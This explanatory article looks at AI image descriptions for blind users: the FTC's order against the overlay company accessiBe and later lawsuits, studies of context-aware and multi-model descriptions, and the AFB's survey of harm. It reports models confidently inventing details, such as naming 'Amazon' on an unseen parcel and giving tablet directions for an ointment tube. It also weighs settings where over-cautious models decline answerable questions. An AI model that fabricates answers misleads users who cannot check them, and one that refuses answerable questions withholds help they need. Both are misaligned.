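The case began with complaints from the public. One came from the deafblind lawyer and author Haben Girma, according to *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (LFLegal, 2025) by Lainey Feingold, a lawyer who has represented blind people since 1995. The commissioners voted 5–0 in January 2025 to accept a proposed settlement and, after public comment, approved the final version 3–0 in April.

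The FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated 21 April 2025, required accessiBe to pay $1 million, which the agency may use for refunds. It forbids the company to claim that its automated products can make any site meet WCAG, or keep it compliant, without reliable evidence from qualified people using methods their profession accepts. accessiBe needs the same kind of evidence for any claim about the products' benefits or performance, so it would need it to advertise accurate image descriptions again. The company must also disclose its ties to endorsers, and tell customers before they pay that the software won't fix other companies' pages. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $51,744.

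The FTC order does not stop accessiBe from selling accessWidget or generating alt text, and it does not require the company to correct any descriptions. The FTC brought the case over what accessiBe told its customers, and the counts concern WCAG claims and disguised advertising, not harm to blind visitors. Feingold described such harm in her comment to the FTC, saying that she had heard from "countless blind people" whom overlays had blocked from using websites. She opposes these products and gives no specific number, but her clients use screen readers.

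accessiBe settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In accessiBe's *Our response to the FTC settlement*, its founder, Dekel Skoop, said that the company disagreed with them but wanted to concentrate on its products. It argued that the claims rested largely on outdated information from 2019 to 2022, that it and outside experts could not reproduce many of the errors, and that the FTC might have used flawed tests. It also pointed out that the agency had not challenged its ability to make sites comply with the ADA.

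Some of this may be right, because software and websites change and an error from 2021 may well be gone by 2025. For the same reason, failing to reproduce an error later doesn't show that it never occurred. The FTC's charge was that the claims were false or lacked support when the company made them. The response also leaves out the internal tests, which criticism of the FTC's methods can't account for. The point about the ADA is accurate but narrow, because that law sets no technical standard that a private company's website could be shown to meet.

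### Lawsuits since the order

Tribeca Skin Center, a New York dermatology practice and accessiBe customer, had already filed a class action against the company on 24 June 2024 (LFLegal, 2024). Dillon Music and Safe Life Defense are now plaintiffs too. *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026), a commentary on accessibility law, reports that all three businesses bought accessWidget and that blind people's lawyers sued them anyway. When they asked for the legal support accessiBe had promised, they got an audit that found their sites compliant, an opinion that the suits were invalid, and a referral to a lawyer they would have to pay themselves.

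On 31 March 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed most of the claims but let the main one continue, which alleges that accessiBe broke its contract by failing to deliver WCAG compliance. The company's terms of service capped its liability to a customer at six months' fees or $50, whichever was greater. Under New York law, a nominal limit like that doesn't protect a company that was grossly negligent, and the judge found the allegation of gross negligence plausible because of the internal tests. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't establish them. Castel gave the FTC settlement no weight.

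A small florist has brought a similar case against UserWay, another overlay company. A February 2026 court report recommended letting key parts of the case proceed, according to an update to LFLegal (2025).

It is less clear whether an overlay helps a site's owner in court. In *Erkan v. David A. Hidalgo*, a judge listed the site's "use of an accessibility widget" among the measures that justified dismissing a suit, and accessiBe presents this as recognition of its product. The owner had made other improvements, so the decision doesn't show how much the widget contributed. The eyewear company Moscot won a dismissal without relying on an overlay. It had worked with an accessibility consultancy since 2023. The consultancy investigated every alleged barrier, including missing alt text, and found that none would have stopped a screen reader user from buying the sunglasses. The plaintiff offered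 no evidence in reply.

The *ADA Accessibility Lawsuit Tracker* (2026) from UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, counted 444 suits in March 2026, and 114 of the defendants used a widget. Widgets therefore don't prevent lawsuits. The count can't show that they make lawsuits more likely, because that depends on how many similar businesses use a widget without being sued.

accessiBe still sells accessWidget and has added products that work on a site's stored code. In September 2026 accessiBe (2026) released Code Agent, a tool for developers, as a beta version. Two months earlier, a release from accessiBe (2026) announced that AI generates 78% of online shops' content and that shops check almost none of it for accessibility. The company earns money from such checks, but its complaint is much the same as the one its critics had made about accessWidget.

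### Descriptions that use the rest of the page

A model that gets only a picture of a sofa in a room can't determine which of the two the page is about. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel built a Chrome extension that also gives the model text from the page. When they first included the whole page in the request, GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, tended to summarise the page instead of describing the picture, so they made the extension select the relevant text first.

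When a user clicks an image, the extension collects the page's title, address and text, plus any alt text. It then scores each piece of text for how likely it is to concern the image:

score = 0.55 × closeness + 0.10 × layout + 0.35 × similarity

Closeness depends on the distance between the text and the picture. Text beside the picture gets a slightly higher layout value (0.9) than text above or below it (0.8). A second model estimates similarity, or how well the words match the picture. With invented values for the hall, "Side entrance, ramp at rear" next to the photograph might get 0.95 for closeness, 0.9 for layout and 0.4 for similarity, giving an overall score of 0.75. A line about parking at the bottom of the page, with 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, would get about 0.30.

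GPT-4V next picks out words from the page that match something visible in the image, such as "Rose Garden" for the flowers in the background, and discards the rest. The software replaces people's names with placeholders, because the model often will not name people, and restores the names after the model writes the description. It produces a long version and a short one.

The researchers first checked whether the page's text misled the model. They took 24 images from shops, news sites, social media and blogs, and generated descriptions in three ways: from the image alone, from the image and the full page code, and with their own method. Two researchers marked all 708 sentences without knowing which method had produced each one. The shares of accurate, objective and relevant sentences were similar for all three methods, but with so few images, the test could have missed a modest difference.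 The errors included adding a small dog to a garden, describing a closed dark door as open, and giving a cabinet three doors instead of four.

The 12 participants then rated both kinds of description for six images, without knowing which was which.

| Rating out of 5 | From the image alone | Using the page |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3.48 | 4.13 |
| Relevance | 3.79 | 4.09 |
| Ease of imagining the picture | 3.33 | 4.08 |
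| Plausibility | 3.27 | 3.75 |

The 12 participants preferred the description that drew on the web page 76% of the time. When they chose the pictures themselves and labels showed which description was which, they preferred it for 16 of 24 pictures. For a sofa listing, 10 of the 12 liked hearing about the wood and the tufted back instead of the light from the window. The other two missed the description of the room, which helped one of them judge how the sofa would go with other furniture. Specialist words were a problem for two people, who didn't know what a Grammy trophy looks like and wanted the plainer description's "gold gramophone" as well.

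Participants found the descriptions more plausible, which is worrying because the researchers' own marking had found them no more accurate. One man said that he trusted the page-based text more because some of its details also appeared on the page. As with the shop's navy blouse, the match isn't evidence of accuracy, because the software took those details from the page. The sofa description mentions a "solid wood frame", but a photograph can't show whether wood is solid. If the seller had lied about the frame, the description would have repeated the lie as if it were visible in the photo.

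Showing both descriptions, as the extension does, gives users some protection because they can compare them, but only if they read both. In the study, participants rarely opened even the longer versions.

The tool also doesn't decide whether an image is decorative. Its designers assumed that anyone who clicks on a picture wants to know what it shows, which is reasonable for a reader's tool. An overlay has to decide whether each image is decorative before anyone clicks.

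### Whether publishers should still write alt text

If readers can get a description of any picture on request, it is less obvious why publishers should have to write one. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen argued in 2024 that accessibility work as practised had failed disabled people, and that AI should generate an interface to suit each user. For images, a wheelchair user could then ask about steps, and someone choosing a wedding venue could ask about the stonework, even if the author hadn't anticipated their questions. Alex Katsarakes, a researcher at the American Foundation for the Blind who opposes replacing authored text, grants in the foundation's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) that conversational tools offer far more than fixed alt text can, and that a vague description is better than silence.

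Katsarakes objects that companies that fill every gap with such descriptions may conclude that they have dealt with accessibility, and calls this "automated inclusion". Feingold similarly argues that overlays keep businesses from properly repairing their websites. In *AI-Generated Images from AI-Generated Alt Text* (2022), the accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli gave image generators his own alt text and the best automatic alternative, then asked sighted readers to compare the results. Automatic descriptions have improved greatly since, but the exercise still lets sighted people see what a description leaves out.

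Author-written descriptions can also save time overall. Suppose an author saves 30 seconds by not describing a picture, and 200 screen reader users each spend 20 seconds getting a description from their own software. Together they spend over an hour. Each user also has to face the risk of a false detail alone, when a sighted editor could have protected all 200 by checking one description. The page-based descriptions that participants liked best also took their names and terms from text that someone had written.

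Supporters of tools that readers run themselves can answer that this compares the software with a conscientious author, which most images don't have. Publishers have had decades to write alt text, yet participants in Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's study estimated that about 94% of images still lack an adequate description. Without on-demand descriptions, blind readers would have no adequate description of those images. The two positions are partly compatible, since a blind reader can use such a tool now while publishers remain responsible for writing alt text. The two sides disagree about whether publishers would stop trying, and neither has measured this.

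Unreviewed automatic alt text added by a website's owner is harder to justify than description tools that readers choose themselves. It uses much the same technology, but the reader didn't choose the model and can't ask it a question. It can also block a better description, because a browser feature that describes only unlabelled images will skip a picture that an overlay has labelled "cooked food". It does help people who have no description tool of their own or don't know how to use one. AFB proposes telling readers that software wrote the text and letting them report errors, which would keep that benefit and remove some of the harm.

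One compromise is to have a person review the software's draft. Accessibility FAST's *AI Generated Image Descriptions*, a Canadian handbook, recommends chatbots as a starting point. *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026), a study of staff who write alt text for research figures, also favours people writing with AI over having AI write alone. But its literature review notes that people over-trust AI-generated captions, and the professionals' trust in AI varied, possibly because some had little experience of it. A sighted editor can check visible details, such as the colour of a door, but after approving forty descriptions in a row may not notice that the next picture is a link.

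## The American Foundation for the Blind's survey of use and harm

The FTC listed false descriptions on the websites of accessiBe's customers but did not report what happened to the people who heard them. In 2025 the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) surveyed 1,735 American adults about AI and asked whether software that describes images had ever made a mistake that hurt them or made their life harder. Among blind and low-vision users, 21% said yes, compared with about 9% of sighted users.

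In March, AFB published *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the whole survey. In August, it published *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), which looks more closely at the people who use image descriptions.

### Who answered

The survey was open to any adult living in the United States from 1 July to 15 October 2025, online, by phone or in American Sign Language. AFB prepared the questions with advice from 19 disability organisations. Participants were volunteers, and one invitation ran in *Dots and Dashes* (2025), a newsletter of the American Council of the Blind. Readers filled in a screening form, and those who qualified received a link to the survey, which took 10 to 45 minutes. AFB offered them a chance to win one of twenty $50 gift cards. Baguhn (2025), an AFB researcher, described the survey to a conference audience in *Expanding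 the Evidence Base*.

The respondents included 1,070 people with a disability or health condition, 368 of them blind or low-vision, and 665 people without disabilities. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) had hoped for a "balanced pool", according to its *New AFB Survey Seeks Better Understanding of AI Usage*, and its newsletter notice specially appealed to people without disabilities. Some of these 665 may have heard of the survey through a blind relative, colleague or client, in which case they would know more about image descriptions than most sighted people.

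All the respondents used AI at least occasionally. Shock and Silverman (2026), in *Working with the Machine*, note that 72% had at least a bachelor's degree, a bias toward educated people that is common in internet surveys. Only about one in ten was over 65, although sight loss is most common in old age. AFB called the study the largest of its kind in a March 2026 press release, but a large sample reduces only random error and doesn't make volunteers typical of blind Americans.

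### Finding the people who use descriptions

The survey asked whether people had used AI to "turn pictures into text", for example to describe pictures or videos or to read text aloud, and 705 people answered "yes" or "I am not sure". Hanuschock and Silverman excluded 10 who skipped the later questions and 73 whose later answers showed that they did not use such tools. That left 622 users, 290 of them blind or low-vision.

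These 290 make up 79% of the blind and low-vision respondents. Since AFB surveyed only people who already used some kind of AI, the share among all blind Americans is probably lower. The question also covered programs that only read text aloud, and neither report separates the results by app or model, so a respondent could have been thinking of a mistake by a current vision-language model or by a much older text reader.

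Reading text was the most common use among blind and low-vision users (93%), followed by describing photos (78%), describing scenes (78%) and finding out details of an object, such as what is in a can (76%). Reading text was also the most common use among sighted users, but only 60% of them used the tools for it. Describing videos was the only use about equally common in both groups, at 39% and 40%.

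### Who reported harm

Ninety of the 622 users said that a mistake had hurt them.

| Group | Users | Reported harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind or low-vision | 290 | 61 | 21.0% |
| Sighted, with another disability | 168 | 14 | 8.3% |
| No disability | 164 | 15 | 9.1% |

The gap between blind and sighted users is about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Sighted people with disabilities reported no more harm than people without disabilities, which suggests the gap is related to sight and not to disability in general.

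The 21% are people who said a mistake "made their life harder," which could mean a wasted ten minutes. When AFB asked the same question about voice assistants, many people described ordinary frustration. The figure is therefore not a rate of injury or financial loss, nor is it an error rate, because it counts people rather than descriptions.

### Heavier use

Blind and low-vision users request many more descriptions than sighted users, so they have more chances to get a harmful one. Hanuschock and Silverman report that 51% of blind and low-vision users used the tools at least daily, 36% weekly and 15% less often. For sighted users they give 9%, 28% and 73%. The figures for sighted users add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong. Changing the last to 63% would bring the total to 100%.

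A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose a daily user gets 365 descriptions a year, a weekly user 52 and an occasional user 12, and one description in 500 does some harm, regardless of who hears it.

| Frequency of use | Chance of at least one harm in a year | Blind and low-vision users | Sighted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 52% | 50% | 9% |
| Weekly | 10% | 35% | 28% |
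| Less often | 2% | 15% | 63% |

About 9% of sighted users would then report harm, which matches the survey. About 30% of blind and low-vision users would report harm (0.50 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.02), but the survey found 21%. Frequency of use alone could therefore explain the whole gap, and blind and low-vision users might even experience less harm per description than sighted users, perhaps because they have learned when to be careful.

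The result depends on the invented figures, and the true chance of harm surely varies between people and tasks. AFB could test the explanation by comparing only daily users, but it would have only about 30 sighted daily users (9% of 332), too few for a precise answer.

### Riskier tasks

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that some blind people use descriptions when more is at stake, such as for financial or medical information. The difference in text reading fits this, since bills and medicine labels are text, which sighted people can normally read for themselves. The describer in the Cornell diary study gave false answers most often about text.

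However, little evidence supports this explanation. The August report quotes two accounts of harm from image descriptions but doesn't count how many of the 90 people had trouble with medicine or money. The survey also didn't measure how often each group used the tools for these things.

### Being unable to check

The August report also suggests that blind users experience more harm because they can't compare the description with the picture. The survey partly tests this, because AFB asked the same question about automatic subtitles for speech, which deaf and hard-of-hearing people can't easily check by ear. Of 54 deaf or hard-of-hearing subtitle users, 13 (24%) reported harm, compared with 14 of 315 nondisabled users (4%).

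The results for disabled people who can hear weaken this evidence. Of these, 57 out of 473 (12%, though the report prints 15%) also reported harm, three times the nondisabled rate. They could check the subtitles as easily as nondisabled people could, so something else must have raised their rate. Frequency of use complicates the comparison here too, since 54% of the deaf and hard-of-hearing users relied on subtitles every day, compared with 20% of the hearing users.

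When people can't check a description, a mistake in it is more likely to harm them but less likely to be reported, because they may never connect the harm with the description. Someone who felt unwell after taking the wrong tablets for a week might blame their illness. The survey can't count such cases, so the gap in actual harm could be wider than the gap in reported harm.

### Higher marks for accuracy

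Disabled users reported more harm overall, but 68% of them called the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. Hanuschock and Silverman don't give separate ratings for blind users, who made up 63% of the disabled group.

The two findings are compatible. If 95% of descriptions are right, a person who requests one a day can fairly call them mostly accurate and still get roughly 18 wrong ones a year.

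The higher ratings may also come from errors that blind users never noticed. Silverman and colleagues argue for this by pointing out that the pattern was reversed for subtitles, which 50% of disabled users and 59% of nondisabled users rated mostly accurate. They conclude that disabled people are better at detecting errors in subtitles than in image descriptions. But about nine in ten of the disabled subtitle users could hear, so the reversal is weak evidence about people who can't check for errors.

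The higher ratings may have other causes. Sighted people may use the tools for different pictures, or judge the descriptions more strictly because they could have described the pictures themselves. A blind user may be comparing the description with having none. The survey can't separate these causes from unnoticed errors, because AFB had only people's opinions of the descriptions, not the descriptions themselves.

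### A tube of ointment and a tax form

One respondent used AI to read the packaging of a tube of skin medicine. When asked for the directions, the software replied, "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The respondent knew that a tube doesn't contain tablets, and now always asks a person instead of using AI for this.

The instruction would suit some other medicine, and the mistake was easy to catch only because it didn't match what the respondent was holding. A wrong number of daily applications would have sounded normal, as the mistaken doses in the Cornell diary did.

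Another respondent used AI to read and fill in tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. The software gave "some very incorrect information" that would have led to serious mistakes in the filing. This time the answer doesn't seem to have looked wrong, and the respondent avoided the mistakes by checking with another person.

Both people caught the error before it caused the harm they feared, but each lost time, and the first stopped using the software for one purpose. Some of the 61 reports from blind and low-vision users may therefore be near misses. Near misses show that the software can give dangerous answers, which the next person may not catch, but they shouldn't be counted as injuries.

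A blind job applicant reported taking an automated test that required decisions based on pictures. The applicant used ChatGPT to describe them, but the descriptions kept changing. The applicant didn't get the job and thought the inconsistent descriptions could have contributed. It is impossible to tell whether they did, since the applicant doesn't know which descriptions were right or how the employer judged the answers.

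### Private papers

Tax forms and prescriptions are also private. AFB asked users of image descriptions whether they would rather have AI or a person read them something sensitive. If the tool did not save or share the images, 60% of both disabled and nondisabled users preferred AI. If the tool shared the images with a technology company, 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users preferred AI.

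In an earlier AFB study, a panel of 32 experts had predicted the first result. According to Baguhn, they agreed that blind people may prefer AI to a human reader for private material, as long as nobody stores it in the cloud.

Preferences therefore depended heavily on what a company does with the picture, which users can't observe. One respondent said of the companies, "It feels like they are snooping". Another was less worried, reasoning that everyone's data is already out there, and complained about hallucinations instead. Running a model on the user's own device would resolve the privacy concern but may reduce accuracy, as it did with the open models that Garg and colleagues tested on flawed photos.

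Hanuschock and Silverman use these answers to challenge a common assumption that disabled people willingly give up privacy for access. The question doesn't quite test that, because the alternative was a human reader, so nobody had to go without the information. People who have no one they trust to read a bank letter face a harder choice. When AFB asked all 1,735 respondents to weigh privacy against the independence and efficiency AI offers, 36% of disabled people put privacy first, compared with 43% of nondisabled people. This small difference slightly supports the assumption.

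### What users and the foundation want changed

Blind and low-vision users mostly asked for help with the camera. One, who is totally blind, wanted to be told to move it left or right, and wanted the phone to turn on its light instead of reporting that the room was dark. Another asked for a larger barcode database, because the software sometimes fails on packages from discount shops such as Aldi. This makes barcodes less useful for checking AI output for people who shop there.

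AFB recommends spoken or tactile cues for taking pictures, control over how much detail a description gives, and no censoring of descriptions without the user's consent. On privacy, it wants companies to explain in the app itself how they use people's data, and to let users switch easily to processing on their own device.

To address errors, AFB asks developers to improve accuracy, to warn people against relying too much on AI for medical information or safety while travelling, and to give blind users ways to confirm what a description says. It also wants apps to help people judge accuracy during setup. These recommendations are too general to build from. A warning at setup would come long before someone picks up a tube of ointment, and AFB doesn't say how a user who is alone could confirm a description.

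AFB also recommends that organisations make documents accessible when they produce them, with AI's help where appropriate, instead of leaving readers to do it with their own tools. This would remove some of the risk without any change to the models. If the tax forms had worked with a screen reader, the respondent who needed them would not have had to use AI to read them.

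## Showing users where descriptions disagree

AFB asked developers to give blind users a way to check a description, but didn't explain how. Chen and colleagues, from the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Berkeley, developed a partial solution. Many blind people already send a photo to two apps and compare the results. The researchers automated this with software that collects nine descriptions of an image and reports where they agree and differ.

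### Matching the claims

A vision-language model picks among the likelier words at each step, so running it twice on the same photo can produce two different descriptions. A clearly visible green door should be green in every description, but if the photo is too dark to show the colour, the door may be green in one description and blue in another.

Asking different models or rewording the question can also reveal uncertainty. When the researchers asked Gemini whether the clothes in a photo matched, its answer was that they didn't really match. When they asked whether the clothes went well with each other, the answer was "a fairly standard casual combination".

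For their main test, the researchers used the same prompt to have GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe every image three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro then split each image's nine descriptions into single claims and grouped those about the same thing. It matched them by meaning, because "a red shirt" and "a crimson top" can be the same claim.

Here are three invented descriptions of one medicine bottle:

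1. "A white bottle of ibuprofen, 200 mg, containing 100 tablets."
2. "A bottle with a blue label that reads Ibuprofen 200 mg. Take one tablet every 4 to 6 hours."
3. "A bottle of 100 ibuprofen tablets, 400 mg."

| Subject | Description 1 | Description 2 | Description 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Ibuprofen | Ibuprofen | Ibuprofen | Agreement |
| Strength | 200 mg | 200 mg | 400 mg | Disagreement |
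| Number of tablets | 100 | – | 100 | Agreement, with one silent |
| Directions | – | One tablet every 4 to 6 hours | – | Mentioned once |
| Label | – | Blue | – | Mentioned once |

The software can present the result in two ways. A "variation-aware description" puts the alternatives into the text itself, as in "ibuprofen tablets, 200 mg (2 of 3) or 400 mg (1 of 3)". A "variation summary" is shorter and sorts the claims under headings:

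- Agreements: The bottle contains 100 ibuprofen tablets.
- Disagreements: Two descriptions give the strength as 200 mg and one as 400 mg.
- Unique mentions: One description gives directions for use, and mentions a blue label.

Someone who heard only the third description would have no reason to doubt the 400 mg. With the summary, they know to check the strength and can ask a volunteer to read out one number instead of the whole label.

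A model also does the grouping, so the grouping can be wrong. If the model treated "maroon" and "red" as the same, it would hide a difference that matters to someone choosing an outfit.

### Fifteen users and nine difficult images

The researchers tested the software over Zoom with 15 people aged 22 to 57 who used screen readers and AI describers. Nine were totally blind and six could perceive some light. The participants listened to descriptions of nine images chosen to be difficult to describe. Three showed things that models often misread, such as a washing machine's control panel. Three were poor photos, including one of medication, and three raised questions of taste, such as whether a shirt and trousers matched.

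Each person heard a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the variation-aware description with the summary for three more. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything that was false, speculative or just opinion. Each column below covers 45 trials.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 7 | 42 | 63 |
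| Speculative claims caught | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims wrongly flagged as false or speculative | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **All flags per image** | **0.53** | **2.24** | **2.62** |
| **Perceived reliability (out of 7)** | **5.78** | **4.76** | **3.93** |

Participants therefore flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined versions as with one description. This overstates how much better they became at spotting errors, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. A stricter test would count how many errors people caught in a given description with and without the other eight.

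Participants flagged more claims as false or speculative with the combined versions, and most of those flags were correct. They were right about 91 of 104 claims (88%), compared with 18 of 23 (78%) with one description.

Before the test, participants rated the reliability of AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They then rated single descriptions of these difficult images at 5.78. The two questions differ, but the ratings suggest that people who are wary of AI descriptions can still believe the one they are hearing. A single description gave them little evidence for judging its accuracy. More than half of their flags (13 of 24) were about missing detail, which is a poor guide to whether the rest of the description is true.

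The fall in perceived reliability was probably justified for these images. Users with calibrated trust would also keep trusting good descriptions, but the study had no set of easy images to test whether they did.

Fourteen of the 15 people preferred some form of comparison to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first. One woman used the summary on a chart of alcohol references in Taylor Swift's lyrics. The models agreed about which album had the most but not about the details, so she went through those carefully. The plain list and the single description tied with an average rank of 3.07 out of 4, and 13 people said the list had too much to take in.

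Comparing descriptions also helped with matters of opinion. Participants flagged only one opinion when they heard single descriptions, but 12 or 13 when they could hear how the models' descriptions differed. One man, who worries about whether his social media photos are appropriate, noticed that one model had called a picture out of focus. He said he would probably have missed this with ChatGPT alone.

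### When agreement misleads

Inconsistencies between descriptions prompted 112 of the 118 flags that participants raised with the combined versions, so they would probably have missed an error that all nine descriptions shared.

Different models can make the same error. In Garg and colleagues' test, a summary for the cropped pack of Sprite Zero would have reported "Pepsi (3 of 4) or Dr Pepper Zero (1 of 4)", and a sensible user would have wrongly picked Pepsi.

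Running one model several times gives even weaker evidence. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o described the top of a coffee table as marble all three times, while Claude described it as glass all three times. Someone who had asked only Claude would have heard no disagreement about the top. Repetition exposes errors that vary between runs, but not errors that a model makes consistently.

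The opposite problem is that true details appear in some runs but not others, because no description covers everything. Suppose each description has a one-in-three chance of mentioning some small, true detail. If the software collects three descriptions, there is a 44% chance that exactly one mentions it (3 × ⅓ × ⅔ × ⅔) and only a 4% chance that all three do. The detail would usually look doubtful or not appear at all.

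In the study, one participant flagged a figure for Romania on a map as unreliable because only some of the models had mentioned it, but the figure was correct. A graduate student heard a chart's axes described only once and said he needed this information, but he wasn't sure it was right.

A description that omits a detail is much weaker evidence against it than one that contradicts it, and the prototype's labels blurred the two. In the coffee table example, a third of the descriptions mentioned a television and none denied it. The percentage version shows this as "a television (33%)", which suggests there probably isn't one. The version in words calls the television "moderately supported" but the glass table top, also at 33%, "poorly supported".

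Five participants preferred labels with counts for each model, four preferred percentages, four wanted no labels and two wanted words. Counts for each model are the most useful for judging evidence, since "3 of 3 Claude" shows that the support comes from a single source, although one participant pointed out that these counts are more to keep track of.

Disagreement is most useful when it prompts users to check a detail without the software. The graduate student noted that if one model called a bottle square and another called it round, he could feel its shape and then discount the model that was wrong. *The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) proposes that describers take account of which details a user can verify without the software. A user can feel a bottle's shape but not its colour, and can check the background of a photo more easily if it was taken at home than if it was taken outdoors.

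### Exploring an image by touch

Sighted people can check an image recogniser by looking at the picture, or at a heat map that highlights the parts the model relied on. Neither helps someone who can't see the picture. Choudhury searched four main outlets for accessibility research and found 1,092 papers on accessibility that mentioned AI, of which only five dealt with making AI's explanations work for disabled people.

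ImageExplorer, an app from the University of Michigan, lets users move a finger over a picture to hear what is at each point, and double-tap for more detail, such as a person's clothes. If a caption describes a man on a skateboard, but a user exploring the picture hears "stage", "microphone" and "crowd" and never "skateboard", the user has a reason to doubt the caption.

According to *Beyond Being Accurate*, this kind of exploration made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading AI captions did. Anhong Guo, one of the developers, said in the University of Michigan's *U-M team develops two new apps to capture interfaces and images* (2023) that it helped people make better-informed judgements about whether a caption was accurate. The same article lists the app's occasional conflicting information as a flaw. Those conflicts help users judge a caption, much like the disagreements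 in Chen and colleagues' summaries. The conflicts also have the same limit, because software both names the parts and writes the caption, and can make the same mistake in each.

Exploring by touch takes effort, and few people seem to have made a habit of it. Over 12 months on Apple's App Store, 371 people uploaded 651 images to the app, an average of fewer than two each, according to *ImageExplorer Deployment* (2024).

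### Models that answer anyway

A warning from the model itself would take users much less effort, but only if the model could detect its own guesses. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 open models in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*. They first surveyed 106 people, then built tests around the tasks and problems the respondents described.

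The video tests used clips that blind and low-vision people had filmed at home. The researchers wrote 882 questions about 98 clips, and a third of the questions were about things the clip didn't show. In one example, someone asked what was written on a parcel, and the model replied "Amazon", although the clip didn't show the answer.

| Type of question | Range of scores for seven models |
|---|---|
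| What something looks like, or how many there are | 56% to 78% |
| Where something is | 46% to 64% |
| Something the clip doesn't show | 8% to 18% |

The bottom row probably exaggerates the problem. The only correct answer to those questions was that the clip did not hold enough information. But the instructions to question writers include "Is there an X in the image?" as an example of such a question, and "No" would be a reasonable reply when there is no X. A model could therefore lose marks for replying "No" without misleading anyone, though this does not explain the "Amazon" reply.

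The models also did worse on things that matter particularly to blind people. They recognised everyday objects 52% to 70% of the time, but equipment such as canes and braille readers only 21% to 44% of the time. The researchers asked eight models to read braille from an image, and only one could do so to any useful degree. The models averaged 17% to 45% on blind users' questions translated into 34 other languages, compared with 40% to 76% in English. Faulty translations account for some of that gap, since checkers found errors in about one in six of those they reviewed.

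In Hildebrandt's April 2026 article on this work, Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, says that the hardest questions get the most confident answers. But the scores in the table measure whether models declined to answer, not how confident they sounded. The models tested were also small 2024 models, less capable than those in the main describing apps. However, the leading models in *Knowing When Not to Answer* had the same weakness.

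The probabilities that a model assigns to its words are a poor guide to when it is guessing, and companies don't always release them. Chen and colleagues cite research that found that grouping several answers by meaning measures uncertainty better. Their software takes a similar approach but leaves the judgement to the user.

### What declining to answer costs

Developers can also instruct a model to abstain when the evidence is weak. Karamolegkou and colleagues told models to reply "Not enough information" when a clip didn't contain the answer. Every model improved on the questions it should have declined, but most still got no more than half of them right. Two improved greatly, but then also declined questions they could have answered.

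An invented example shows how much users could lose from such caution. A blind person asks an app 1,000 questions about photos, 200 of which can't be answered from the photos. The developers try three settings.

| | Always answers | Cautious | Very cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 680 | 640 | 440 |
| Wrong answers | 320 | 180 | 50 |
| Declined | 0 | 180 | 510 |
| Right answers withheld, out of those declined | 0 | 40 | 240 |

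The cautious setting avoids 140 wrong answers and withholds 40 right ones. The very cautious setting avoids another 130 wrong answers but withholds another 200 right ones.

Suppose the user calls a volunteer whenever the app declines, and each call takes two minutes. The cautious setting adds 180 calls, or 360 minutes, to avoid 140 wrong answers. It saves time only if a wrong answer wastes more than about 2.6 minutes on average. The very cautious setting adds another 330 calls, which save time only if a wrong answer wastes more than about 5.1 minutes.

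The loss from opening a tin of peas instead of beans may be smaller than either figure, while the loss from taking the wrong dose of a medicine could be far greater. An app should therefore be quicker to decline questions about doses than about tins. Showing the disagreement avoids some of this loss because the app withholds nothing. A user who hears "200 mg (2 of 3) or 400 mg (1 of 3)" can decide whether the difference matters.

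### The time it takes, and what has shipped

Comparing descriptions also takes time. If each of the nine were 160 words long, the median length of Be My AI's replies in the Maryland study, the list would total 1,440 words. A participant would have to listen at 360 words a minute to finish it in the four minutes allowed. The summary is much shorter but still takes longer than one answer.

The Maryland participants used Be My AI about three times a day. If comparing answers took an extra minute, doing it for every use would take about 20 hours a year, and doing it for one use in ten would take about two. The Cornell diary results suggest comparing answers to questions about text, which the app answered far less reliably than it described photos in general. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study were similarly selective when they could try the software on their own pictures. Of the 18 they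 chose, 14 were ones where a mistake could be serious, including a medicine's dosage and a map of a tornado's path.

Comparing models also means sending the picture to several companies instead of one, which is a privacy drawback when it shows a prescription or a bank letter. Live video leaves hardly any time to read out alternatives, so the researchers suggest changing the voice, for example to a softer or questioning tone, when a claim may be unreliable.

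Their software is a research prototype that they plan to release for everyday use. ImageExplorer was released as a free app, which offers both text summaries and exploration by touch, according to its Apple App Store page, *Image-Explorer*. No mainstream describing app seems to match claims across several descriptions. Picture Smart AI in JAWS comes closest, but users have to find the differences between its two descriptions themselves.
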